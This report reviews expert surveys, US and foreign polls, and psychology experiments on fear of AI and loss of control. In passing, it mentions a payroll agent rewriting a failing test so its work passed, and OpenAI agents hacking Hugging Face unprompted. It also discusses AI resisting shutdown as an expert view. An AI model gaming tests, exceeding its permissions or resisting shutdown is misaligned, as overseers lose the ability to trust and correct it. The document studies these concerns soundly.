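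Few AI researchers were alarmed in 2024 if alarm means fear that comes to mind without prompting, but about half were if it means believing there is a substantial chance of catastrophe.

### A controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to identify the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. He emailed 1,090 people who worked or published in machine learning, and 111 answered. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, about a sixth worked in industry, and roughly a tenth were AI safety researchers. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with nine statements, which Field had based on the objections that AI experts raised most often in earlier interviews.

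Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. He calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". In the other view, which he calls "AI as an uncontrollable agent", sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

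Someone who sees AI as a tool will regard the payroll agent that rewrote a failing test as faulty software that the programmer should repair or stop using. Someone who sees AI as an agent will notice that the payroll agent found its own way to a goal, and will wonder what a much more capable system would do if the programmer were in its way.

Field found the clusters in correlations between statements and did not sort his respondents into two camps, so the clusters are looser than their names suggest. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since someone can think newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want engineers to work on it.

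Field's averages also suggest that the groups disagree most about whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Safety researchers' average agreement was 1.3, against 2.9 for academics and 2.7 for industry staff. Safety researchers agreed only slightly more than the other two groups that drives for self-preservation would emerge (3.7 against about 3.4). There were at most about ten safety researchers, so the exact averages are unreliable, but the gap over turning off AI is large enough that it is probably real. Many of the academics and industry staff apparently expect AI to resist being switched off but are less sure that it would succeed. The July attack offers some support to both sides, since OpenAI contained its agents but did so late.

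### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Field also asked how well his respondents knew certain ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea in Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on; 63% had never heard the term or had only heard of it. Another was scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

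Field infers that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it, but the link is often weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with standard machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that they worry because they know less about how the systems work.

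Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether the reading or the worry came first. Reading about instrumental convergence might make a researcher worry, but a researcher who is already worried will read about it. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came through an AI safety fellowship, and people who apply for one are presumably already concerned. They also learn the vocabulary there, so they would help produce the correlation even if reading had never changed anyone's mind.

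Field's survey included an experiment that could separate the two explanations. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts: an essay by Stuart Russell about alignment, Bill Joy's warning from 2000, an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid forecast *Situational Awareness*, or a news article about AI misuse that did not mention existential risk. The respondents then rated the nine statements again. Random assignment meant that concerned people couldn't choose the frightening texts. Concern rose slightly, but by too little to distinguish from chance.

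This is weak evidence against the idea that exposure to the arguments produces concern. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each text, and with groups that small only a large effect would have shown up. A few minutes' reading is also a poor substitute for knowing a subject. Field takes the result as a sign that the two outlooks are hard to shift. That may be so, but it fits badly with his other conclusion, because if sceptics were merely uninformed, informing them should have changed their views more.

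AI Impacts' data suggest that neither explanation accounts for much of the disagreement. If reading about the danger made people much more worried, or if worry led many people to read about it, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject should give far higher estimates of the risk than those who had hardly considered it. Their estimates were only somewhat higher. Bengio, too, knew the arguments for years before they frightened him.

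Bengio changed his view of how soon machines would match people, and such expectations may partly explain both why some researchers read about AI risk and why they worry about it. Someone who thinks very capable AI is close has reason to study what could go wrong and to be afraid. In the UCL survey, 5% of researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work) was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Among the 59 safety leaders, those who expected such AI sooner also tended to see a higher risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

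But O'Donovan and colleagues also found that researchers who think general AI is inevitable are much more likely to want it as quickly as possible, so this belief evidently makes some people afraid and others impatient. Field's respondents also disagreed about whether and when to build general AI. Those who wanted it soon leaned towards agreeing that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, with an average of 3.4 out of 5, compared with 1.8 among those who thought nobody should ever build it.

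## What does the public fear about AI?

Americans fear AI's effect on jobs and what people will do with it more than they fear AI acting by itself. In the autumn of 2026, most also told pollsters that AI might threaten human survival. But a few months earlier, hardly any voters had put AI among their most important issues, and most of the growth in general concern dates from 2023. The polls measure perceived loss of control, since very few respondents have seen how an AI company supervises its systems.

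### How many people fear extinction?

The autumn polls give very different figures for the fear that AI could end humanity. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll taken in mid-September, just after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos asked about several dangers of AI, and 33% of adults saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

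The polls mostly agree if we count only the strongest answers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% were "very concerned". In Politico's, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 20% saw a significant risk, for a total of 37%, as The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports. Both figures are close to the 33% who saw a high risk in October. So roughly a third of Americans take the danger very seriously, and another quarter to a third express milder concern when a pollster asks. The headline of Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, covers both groups, but someone who sees a moderate risk isn't necessarily terrified.

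### Fears about the three kinds of control

The same polls covered the pace of AI development, AI companies and people's own lives. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports the Associated Press-NORC Center results published on 8 October. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports the results from Reuters and Ipsos.

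| Control over | Poll | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Quinnipiac | Published 30 September, US adults | Future AI threatening human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| The system | Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| The system | AP-NORC | 24–28 September, US adults | Government ensuring that AI stays under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |
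| Development | AP-NORC | As above | Pace of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| Development | Quinnipiac | As above | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% not so much or none at all |
| Development | Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults | Slowing AI development | 55% a good thing, 13% a bad thing |
| One's own life | ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | AI eliminating many jobs | 65% high risk |
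| One's own life | ABC/Post/Ipsos | As above | People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% high risk |

Many people fear that AI will act on its own to harm humans, but more fear that humans will use it to cause harm. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, reports that most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would misuse them.

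People can worry about misuse without thinking that AI is out of control. A fraudster whose AI system obeys him is in control of it. The public's complaint is that nobody stopped him from getting it, which is closer to a fear about control over AI development. The AI researchers in the UCL survey likewise mentioned misuse far more often than existential risk.

Some poll questions don't show whether people fear losing control of AI or something else. In the ABC poll, the danger most often rated as high was AI hacking secure computer systems, at 73%. OpenAI's agents had done this to Hugging Face in July without anyone telling them to, but a criminal could also use AI for it, and the answers don't distinguish the two. The AP-NORC question about human control doesn't specify which humans should have it, and few people would say that AI should escape human control. About as many respondents wanted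 the government to protect workers, so the 80% doesn't show that losing control of AI is their main worry.

### Distrust of the people in charge

Few Americans trust the companies that develop AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, only 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which covered businesses in general, found that 27% of adults trusted them a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Yet in the Politico poll, as Landymore reports, only 26% thought that AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. Many people apparently distrust these executives but still believe their warnings. That is reasonable if they think executives are more credible when they warn against their own product than when they praise it.

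They don't trust the government much more. Fox News reported that 63% of registered voters doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly, little changed since 2023. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party on AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to the Associated Press that the president was letting companies do whatever they wanted, but she didn't expect the Democrats to do better. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported on a December 2025 poll that asked 1,001 voters who should oversee AI. The tech industry itself came first with 28%, just ahead of state governments and Congress. Given how much voters distrust companies, this probably reflects low expectations of the alternatives more than confidence in the industry.

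Support for slowing AI development is broad, but its size depends on the options a poll offers. When Quinnipiac offered four options about pace, 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, for a total of 77%. When Politico asked people to choose between a pause and continuing for the sake of AI's potential benefits, only 48% chose the pause, while 31% chose continuing. Reuters and Ipsos let people say they were unsure, and about a third either did so or gave no answer. The most popular measure, supported by 86% in the Quinnipiac poll, was a requirement that developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down.

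Voters were already worried about AI in July 2023, when YouGov questioned 1,001 of them for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 72% wanted slower development and 8% faster, and 82% didn't trust tech executives to regulate AI. Three in four Democrats, and the same share of Republicans, believed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, who thought the poll showed a gap between elite and popular opinion. That gap has since narrowed as elite opinion has moved closer to the public's. By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slower pace, which most voters had supported three years earlier.

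### Jobs and decisions

Many more people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than worry about losing their own. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults conducted in March, found that 70% thought AI would reduce job opportunities. Only 30% of those with jobs were concerned that AI might make their own obsolete. One of the university's researchers suggested that people may be overconfident about themselves, but the two answers could also both be correct. If AI eliminated one job in five, for example, there would be fewer jobs, but most workers would keep theirs.

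Other polls also find that people see AI as more harmful to society than to themselves. In October, 57% of adults told ABC and its partners that AI was bad for society, but they split almost evenly on whether it was good or bad for them personally. Fox News (2026) reported in April that 63% of voters thought AI would hurt privacy and 56% thought it would hurt job creation, while 30% thought it would hurt their own lives.

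Young adults feel the threat to jobs more directly. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios notes that research suggests the share of jobs actually lost is smaller. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because dozens of people who know the same dismissed worker could all truthfully answer yes. An employer may also blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

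People can lose control over their lives without losing their jobs, for example if a machine decides whether they get a loan. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. For each of these decisions, about half (45% to 54%) didn't want AI involved at all. Yet 72% had used a major AI tool, and 27% used one every day. In a Quinnipiac poll in March, 80% said they wouldn't take a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor. These people mostly accept AI as a tool but object to it having authority over them, and that objection would still apply if the AI worked perfectly.

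### Did the events of 2026 make people more afraid?

Events seem to have changed general attitudes less than the headlines suggest. The longest series comes from Pew Research Center, which has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited, by age:

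| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Fourteen points of the 15-point rise among all adults came between December 2022 and August 2023. Pew ran the first of those surveys within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and the second after the release of GPT-4 and the open letters and public warnings of spring 2023. Pew had worded its question slightly differently in 2021, but it used identical wording in these two surveys. The total has hardly changed since August 2023.

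The last survey in the series ended on 28 June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026), before the attack on Hugging Face. The survey also does not measure how strong people's concern is. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and now lies awake worrying about AI would give the same answer both times.

Other polls, which do cover the summer, also show little movement. Quinnipiac found that 44% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 and 53% that September. The rise came before the July attack and the September resignation, and no comparable rise followed them. Reuters and Ipsos found that 36% thought AI was having a negative effect on society in August and 39% in September, a change about as large as the poll's margin of error. YouGov (2026) found around the start of June that 65% thought AI was advancing too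 quickly, and AP-NORC's figure in late September was 64%.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of people said they had followed reports of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Many may already have held a low opinion of AI. The Washington Times (2026) reported a spring NBC News poll in which 26% of voters viewed AI favourably. Only Iran scored lower among the people, institutions and countries on the list.

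It's harder to tell whether fear of extinction grew, because no earlier poll used the same wording as the autumn polls. The closest match is the 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, where the figure was three in four, about the same as Quinnipiac's 73%. Both questions were easy to agree with, so the share of people who are very afraid could have grown even if the total didn't.

Fear for jobs rose more clearly. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and the share of workers concerned about their own jobs rose from 21% to 30%. In Pew's surveys, the share expecting fewer jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Concern was already high in August 2025, when 71% were concerned that AI would permanently put too many people out of work, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025).

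Anger rose too, with Rutgers finding that 19% of Americans were angry about AI in late 2024 and 30% in the summer of 2026. The later interviews ran from 5 July to 1 August, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, so a little of the increase could be a reaction to it, but much else had happened in the more than 18 months between the surveys. Rutgers also used volunteers from an online panel, weighted to resemble the population, which is less reliable than a random sample. People are usually angry at somebody, so the increase fits better with resentment of the companies than with fear of machines, though this is a guess.

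### Age and party

Overall concern in Pew's surveys has barely changed since 2023, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Samples of single age groups are small, but both changes continued over several surveys, so they are probably real. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose even more, from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Among all adults, the share was 40% in 2023, fell to 31% by 2025 and then rose to 39%.

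Jobs are the most likely reason. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of Generation Z, the youngest adults, expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 57% of the oldest group. But slightly fewer of Generation Z (35%) than of baby boomers (39%) were "very concerned" about AI in general. Young people have some grounds for worrying about work in particular, because studies cited by Bengio and colleagues found that employment was falling among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI.

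The polls disagree about how views on the pace of AI development vary with age. AP-NORC found that 70% of adults under 30 thought development was too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026). But in YouGov's poll four months earlier, adults under 45 were more likely than older adults to call the pace about right (28% to 18%).

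In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity from AI, and 17% of each group thought its destruction almost certain. The two groups disagreed more about what to do. Harris voters preferred a pause to continued development by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were nearly evenly divided, at 44% to 40%.

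The partisan gap over the pace of AI may have widened. Around the start of June, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, AP-NORC put the figures at 76% and 54%. Part of the change may come from differences in the pollsters' methods, but Trump had spent September rejecting calls for a slowdown, and some of his supporters may have followed him. Rutgers found that in late 2024 Democrats were more confident than Republicans, by 56% to 45%, that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, Republicans were more confident, by 56% to 44%. Clear majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation.

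### Other countries

Americans seem to be more worried about AI than most. Pew Research Center (2023), in a summary it has since updated, reports that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, and that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries it has polled. Expectations of government may also differ widely between countries. A KPMG study of 17 countries, which Axios cited in 2023, found that 86% of people in China were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49% in the United States and 45% in Britain. Respondents in China may be reluctant to criticize their government to a stranger, but India's figure was also high, at 70%.

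In Russia, the polling firm Russian Field and the magazine Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online on 3–6 November 2026 whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) reported that more than 60% called the fears justified, but the figures it gave, 18% for definitely justified and 41% for rather justified, add up to 59%. Rounding can't account for the difference. Another 31% called the fears exaggerated.

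Among Russians, the share who thought the fears were justified rose with age, from 49% of those under 30 to 68% of those over 60. In most American polls, young people are at least as worried as older people. This difference may be partly due to the Russian question, which mentioned control but not jobs, the subject young Americans are most pessimistic about.

### Agreeing with a fear and acting on it

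When pollsters ask whether AI might wipe out humanity, people only have to judge an idea they have been given. When pollsters ask what matters most to them, AI is only one possible answer, alongside rent, wages and their children's schools. The second question is a better guide to what occupies people from day to day, and the first to what they believe when they think about AI.

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI as a top issue, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. The poll took place before the July attack, and AI may rank higher now.

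Many people trust neither party on AI, so a voter who fears it may see no way to vote on the issue. It would be too harsh to say that such voters don't care. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his first concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which machines kill nearly everyone, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Someone who feels this way could believe the worst about AI and still vote on other issues, such as petrol prices.

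Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, offers another explanation: the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI affecting their own lives. This would help explain why the attack on Hugging Face changed so little, since most voters had probably never heard of the company. Jain expects opinion to move quickly once the harm is real. He compares it to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how strongly voters would react when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. His poll provides a little evidence for this, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two where AI is already most common.

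## Does a sense of lost control cause fear of AI?

A sense of lost control probably adds to people's fear of AI, but the experiments so far don't prove it. For the claim to be true, something about AI has to make people feel they are losing control, and that feeling has to frighten them. The first step has good experimental evidence, but the best evidence for the second is a correlation in a survey of 300 people, which could have other causes. Psychologists have also shown that people find AI somewhat more threatening when it acts on its own, but they may be reacting to something other than lost control.

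### What two older theories predict

The American psychologist Paul Slovic studied why people fear some hazards much more than others that kill more people. He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, such as handguns, pesticides and nuclear power, on qualities like how new each one was and how much people could control it. Many of the ratings were correlated, and in *Perception of Risk* (1987) Slovic grouped them into two main factors, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. Unfamiliarity is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. Dread better predicted how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. College students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth.

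AI seems to have most of the qualities on both lists, so Slovic's findings predict that people will fear it more than its record of harm would suggest and will want strict rules for it. Polls fit this prediction. But his findings also suggest that people should grow calmer as AI becomes familiar, and this doesn't seem to be happening. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a psychiatric review, reports growing anxiety, mainly about careers, among young adults who often use generative AI.

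Slovic's method also can't show whether lack of control causes dread. A person may call nuclear power uncontrollable because she is terrified of it. To find out which comes first, researchers have to change how much control people have, or think they have, and see whether their fear changes.

Compensatory control theory, which the psychologist Aaron Kay and colleagues set out in 2008, makes a different prediction. It holds that people need to believe the world is orderly, so those who feel little control over their own lives will look for order elsewhere, for example in a strong government or a God who directs events. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that people who feel powerless will want the state to take charge. They may also come to believe that somebody is secretly running everything, since even a hostile plan is a kind of order. The theory doesn't clearly predict more fear, because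 finding order elsewhere, perhaps for some people even in AI, ought to bring some relief.

The evidence for this theory is weaker than the evidence for Slovic's. In one of the original experiments, people who had recalled an event they couldn't control expressed more belief in a controlling God. Hoogeveen and colleagues (2018) repeated the test with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States and found no increase.

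### When a government relies on AI

The clearest evidence that AI can make people feel a loss of control comes from Britain. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analysed the answers of 1,198 people from an online panel, whom they had chosen to resemble the population in age, sex and politics. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, one about taxes, one about welfare benefits and one about bail decisions. For each description, chance decided which of five versions the person saw:

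- Human officials do the work, as they do now.
- AI handles routine tasks, with clear benefits.
- AI brings the same benefits, but the state comes to depend on it and loses human expertise.
- AI brings the same benefits, but people may be unable to challenge its decisions.
- AI brings the same benefits, but nobody can see properly how it reaches its decisions.

After each description, people rated two statements on a scale from 1 to 7. One was "In this country, we are losing control over the important decisions of government", and the other was about anonymous forces making decisions that affected their lives. The average rating was 4.14 for human officials, about 4.5 when AI only brought benefits, and 5.43 when the government depended on AI. The other two warnings had almost the same effect. The share of people who felt a lack of control, measured as a score above the midpoint of the scale,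 was 45.4% with human officials and 81.6% when the government depended on AI.

The working paper also gives 45.4% as the share of people who wanted more AI in government after reading about human officials. The repeated figure may be a coincidence or a copying error, but the averages show the same pattern without it.

The jump from 45.4% to 81.6% overstates how alarming AI was in this experiment. Most of the increase came from the warning that the government would lose some of its ability to act without AI, and readers could be expected to report a loss of control after seeing it. Wuttke and colleagues also didn't test a version in which human officials made decisions that nobody could understand or challenge. A secretive tax office with no appeals might make people feel just as powerless, so the experiment can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of unaccountable power.

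The smaller increase of 0.36 points is better evidence about AI itself, because that version praised AI and gave no warning. Wuttke and colleagues found the increase in all three areas of government, but it is modest and they had not predicted it.

People who read the favourable version also trusted the government more than those who read about human officials, by 3.71 to 3.21 on average, even though they felt less in control. This is evidence against the idea that losing control is frightening in itself. Airline passengers give up nearly all control to the pilot, and most of them are content because they expect to arrive. People may mind losing control mainly when they expect to need it back. The British readers' trust fell only when the text mentioned dependence, decisions that could not be challenged, or secrecy, and then between 65.6% and 70.5% of them wanted less AI.

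The fall in trust doesn't fit a simple version of compensatory control theory either, since people who felt less control didn't turn to the government for order. But here the government was giving control away, so people were unlikely to turn to it.

Wuttke and colleagues measured trust and the feeling of losing control, but not fear. We need experiments that measured threat to learn whether a sense of lost control causes fear.

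### Machines that act on their own

An early experiment, *Can We Control It?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017), compared reactions to robots that were or were not autonomous, meaning able to act without human direction. According to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026), people saw autonomous robots as a greater threat, both to human safety and resources and to human identity and uniqueness, and were more willing to halt robotics research. Hofstadter's distress about machines that compose like Chopin largely concerned human identity and uniqueness. The experiment took place years before most people had used a chatbot, so the robots were largely hypothetical to participants.

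Pauketat and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 2,702 American adults to separate the effects of autonomy from those of sentience, the capacity to sense and feel, because stories about AI usually combine the two. They registered their predictions beforehand. Participants read about an imaginary office assistant called Corion. In the autonomous version, a cool breeze cooled the room, and Corion turned itself on, gave up its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat. In the other version, Corion couldn't turn itself on and stayed off until somebody needed a calculation. Participants then rated how much they agreed that AI in general may harm people, including future generations.

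| Experiment | Participants | What varied | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | Small increase | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | Not tested | Small increase |
| 3 | 741 | Both | Small increase | None found |
| 4 | 1,451 | Both | Very small increase | None found |

In the first experiment, the autonomous version raised perceived harm by about half a point on a seven-point scale. In the fourth and largest, autonomy accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation in people's answers, and the result was barely statistically significant. The effect is probably real, because it appeared all three times, but it is much too small to explain why some people are terrified of AI and others are not.

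Autonomy didn't increase support for banning advanced AI in any of these experiments, although people who thought AI more harmful generally supported bans more. Autonomy did make people more likely to think that AI systems deserve respect and fair treatment, so they seem to feel some sympathy for autonomous AI as well as suspicion.

The results for sentience are less consistent. In the second experiment, participants saw a Corion that could feel as more dangerous, but also as more autonomous, even though its description didn't include autonomy. When Pauketat and colleagues described the two qualities separately, sentience no longer increased perceived harm. One explanation they suggest is that people worry about sentient machines mainly because they assume such machines will act autonomously. ChatGPT had also come out by the third experiment, and the change in news about AI could have affected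 the results.

Corion is a mild test of the fear of losing control. It neglects its calculations to read about the weather, and nobody tries to stop it. A machine that refused to be switched off would presumably cause more alarm. Participants also read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime, which may have made some sympathize with it. The experiments don't show that lost control caused the increase. Readers of the autonomous version credited Corion with more of a mind, so its ability may have worried them rather than its independence.

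Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Suspicious of AI?*, used more familiar products. In their first experiment, 400 Americans read about ShopWise, an AI that recommends goods in a shopping app. Some read that it needed instructions from users, and others that it worked without them. Perceived threat to society averaged 2.66 out of 7 in the first group and 3.31 in the second. Belief in conspiracy theories about the product was also higher in the second group, at 3.74 compared with 2.83. A second experiment, about a bank's chatbot, and a third, with 797 people in the United States and China, also found more belief in conspiracies when the AI was more autonomous.

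"Conspiracy" has a broad meaning here. One statement was that governments or corporations used ShopWise to collect personal information in order to control society. Another, from an earlier survey by the same team, was that governments and corporations use AI to monitor people constantly. A person could agree with much of that after reading about ordinary advertising and police cameras. Zhao and colleagues also made the AI seem threatening by describing it in ways that raised privacy concerns, so people may have disliked being watched, whether or not they thought the AI was out of control. All the averages were below the middle of the scale, so the typical participant wasn't convinced of any conspiracy.

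### Do warnings and wording make people more afraid?

Few people have seen an AI agent escape its operators, so most fear of such agents must come from what people read and hear. Some critics blame words like "think" and "decide", which they say make software sound like a creature with plans of its own. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim with 815 American adults between January and May 2026.

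Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and answered more questions. The articles came in two versions with the same content but different wording. One said that nobody fully understands how large language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind the models. Hou and colleagues did the same with articles about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube and Netflix.

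The humanlike wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. For both technologies combined, the results favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control, and were inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the evidence about losing control was inconclusive, so a small effect remains possible. The study also can't show what years of such language might do, because it tested only one reading session.

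The result fits with the Corion experiments. Pauketat and colleagues changed what the machine could do, and people became slightly more worried. Hou and colleagues changed only the wording of their articles, and both versions told readers that nobody fully understands these systems, which is surely the more disturbing part.

The remaining 97 of the 815 participants read articles that openly warned of catastrophe. Afterwards they had a much more negative view of AI's effect on society. The data fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change. They also had less confidence that testing could make AI safe, but that result is weaker than it looks because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in a fixed order. The second set may simply have drawn more negative answers. They did the same for fear of losing control, and the result was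 inconclusive. The warnings therefore made people think worse of AI, but this experiment doesn't show that fear of losing control was the reason.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, examined a related worry, that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as bias and misinformation. In three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe but didn't reduce concern about immediate harms, which remained much greater. The experiments didn't test how these topics compete for news coverage or politicians' time, though, so talk of catastrophe could still displace present harms in public debate even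 if individual readers worry about both.

A live event appeared to have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked the audience to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded and to choose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

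About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 of them. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median makes the change look larger than it was because it could only jump from one answer range to the next. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of these 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. Similarly, in Field's experiment, short texts about AI risk barely changed AI researchers' minds. People who already have an opinion are presumably harder to persuade.

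We can't infer from these figures how the public would respond. People who attend an evening talk to hear that everyone will die are already interested in the subject, and before the talk their median estimate was ten times that of the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and the speaker helped to write the report. Some listeners may also have given the answer they thought he wanted, even though the survey was anonymous. Nor does a higher estimate show that listeners became more afraid, since someone can be persuaded that AI is very dangerous without feeling fear.

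### What AI anxiety scales measure

Psychologists measure AI anxiety, meaning fear or unease about AI, with questionnaires. The best known is the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, on which people rate statements from 1 to 7. Jo lists its four parts, which Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Born to Fear the Machine?*, explain in more detail:

- Learning anxiety is unease about having to learn and use AI.
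- Job replacement anxiety is the fear that AI will take over people's work.
- Sociotechnical blindness covers fears that AI will malfunction, that people will misuse it or that it will escape human oversight.
- Configuration anxiety is discomfort with humanlike machines.

Only the third part concerns loss of control, and it mixes an AI that escapes its operators with one that obeys a criminal. Someone who expects a machine takeover and someone who can't use the new software at the office could both get a high total score, so researchers who report only the total can't tell them apart.

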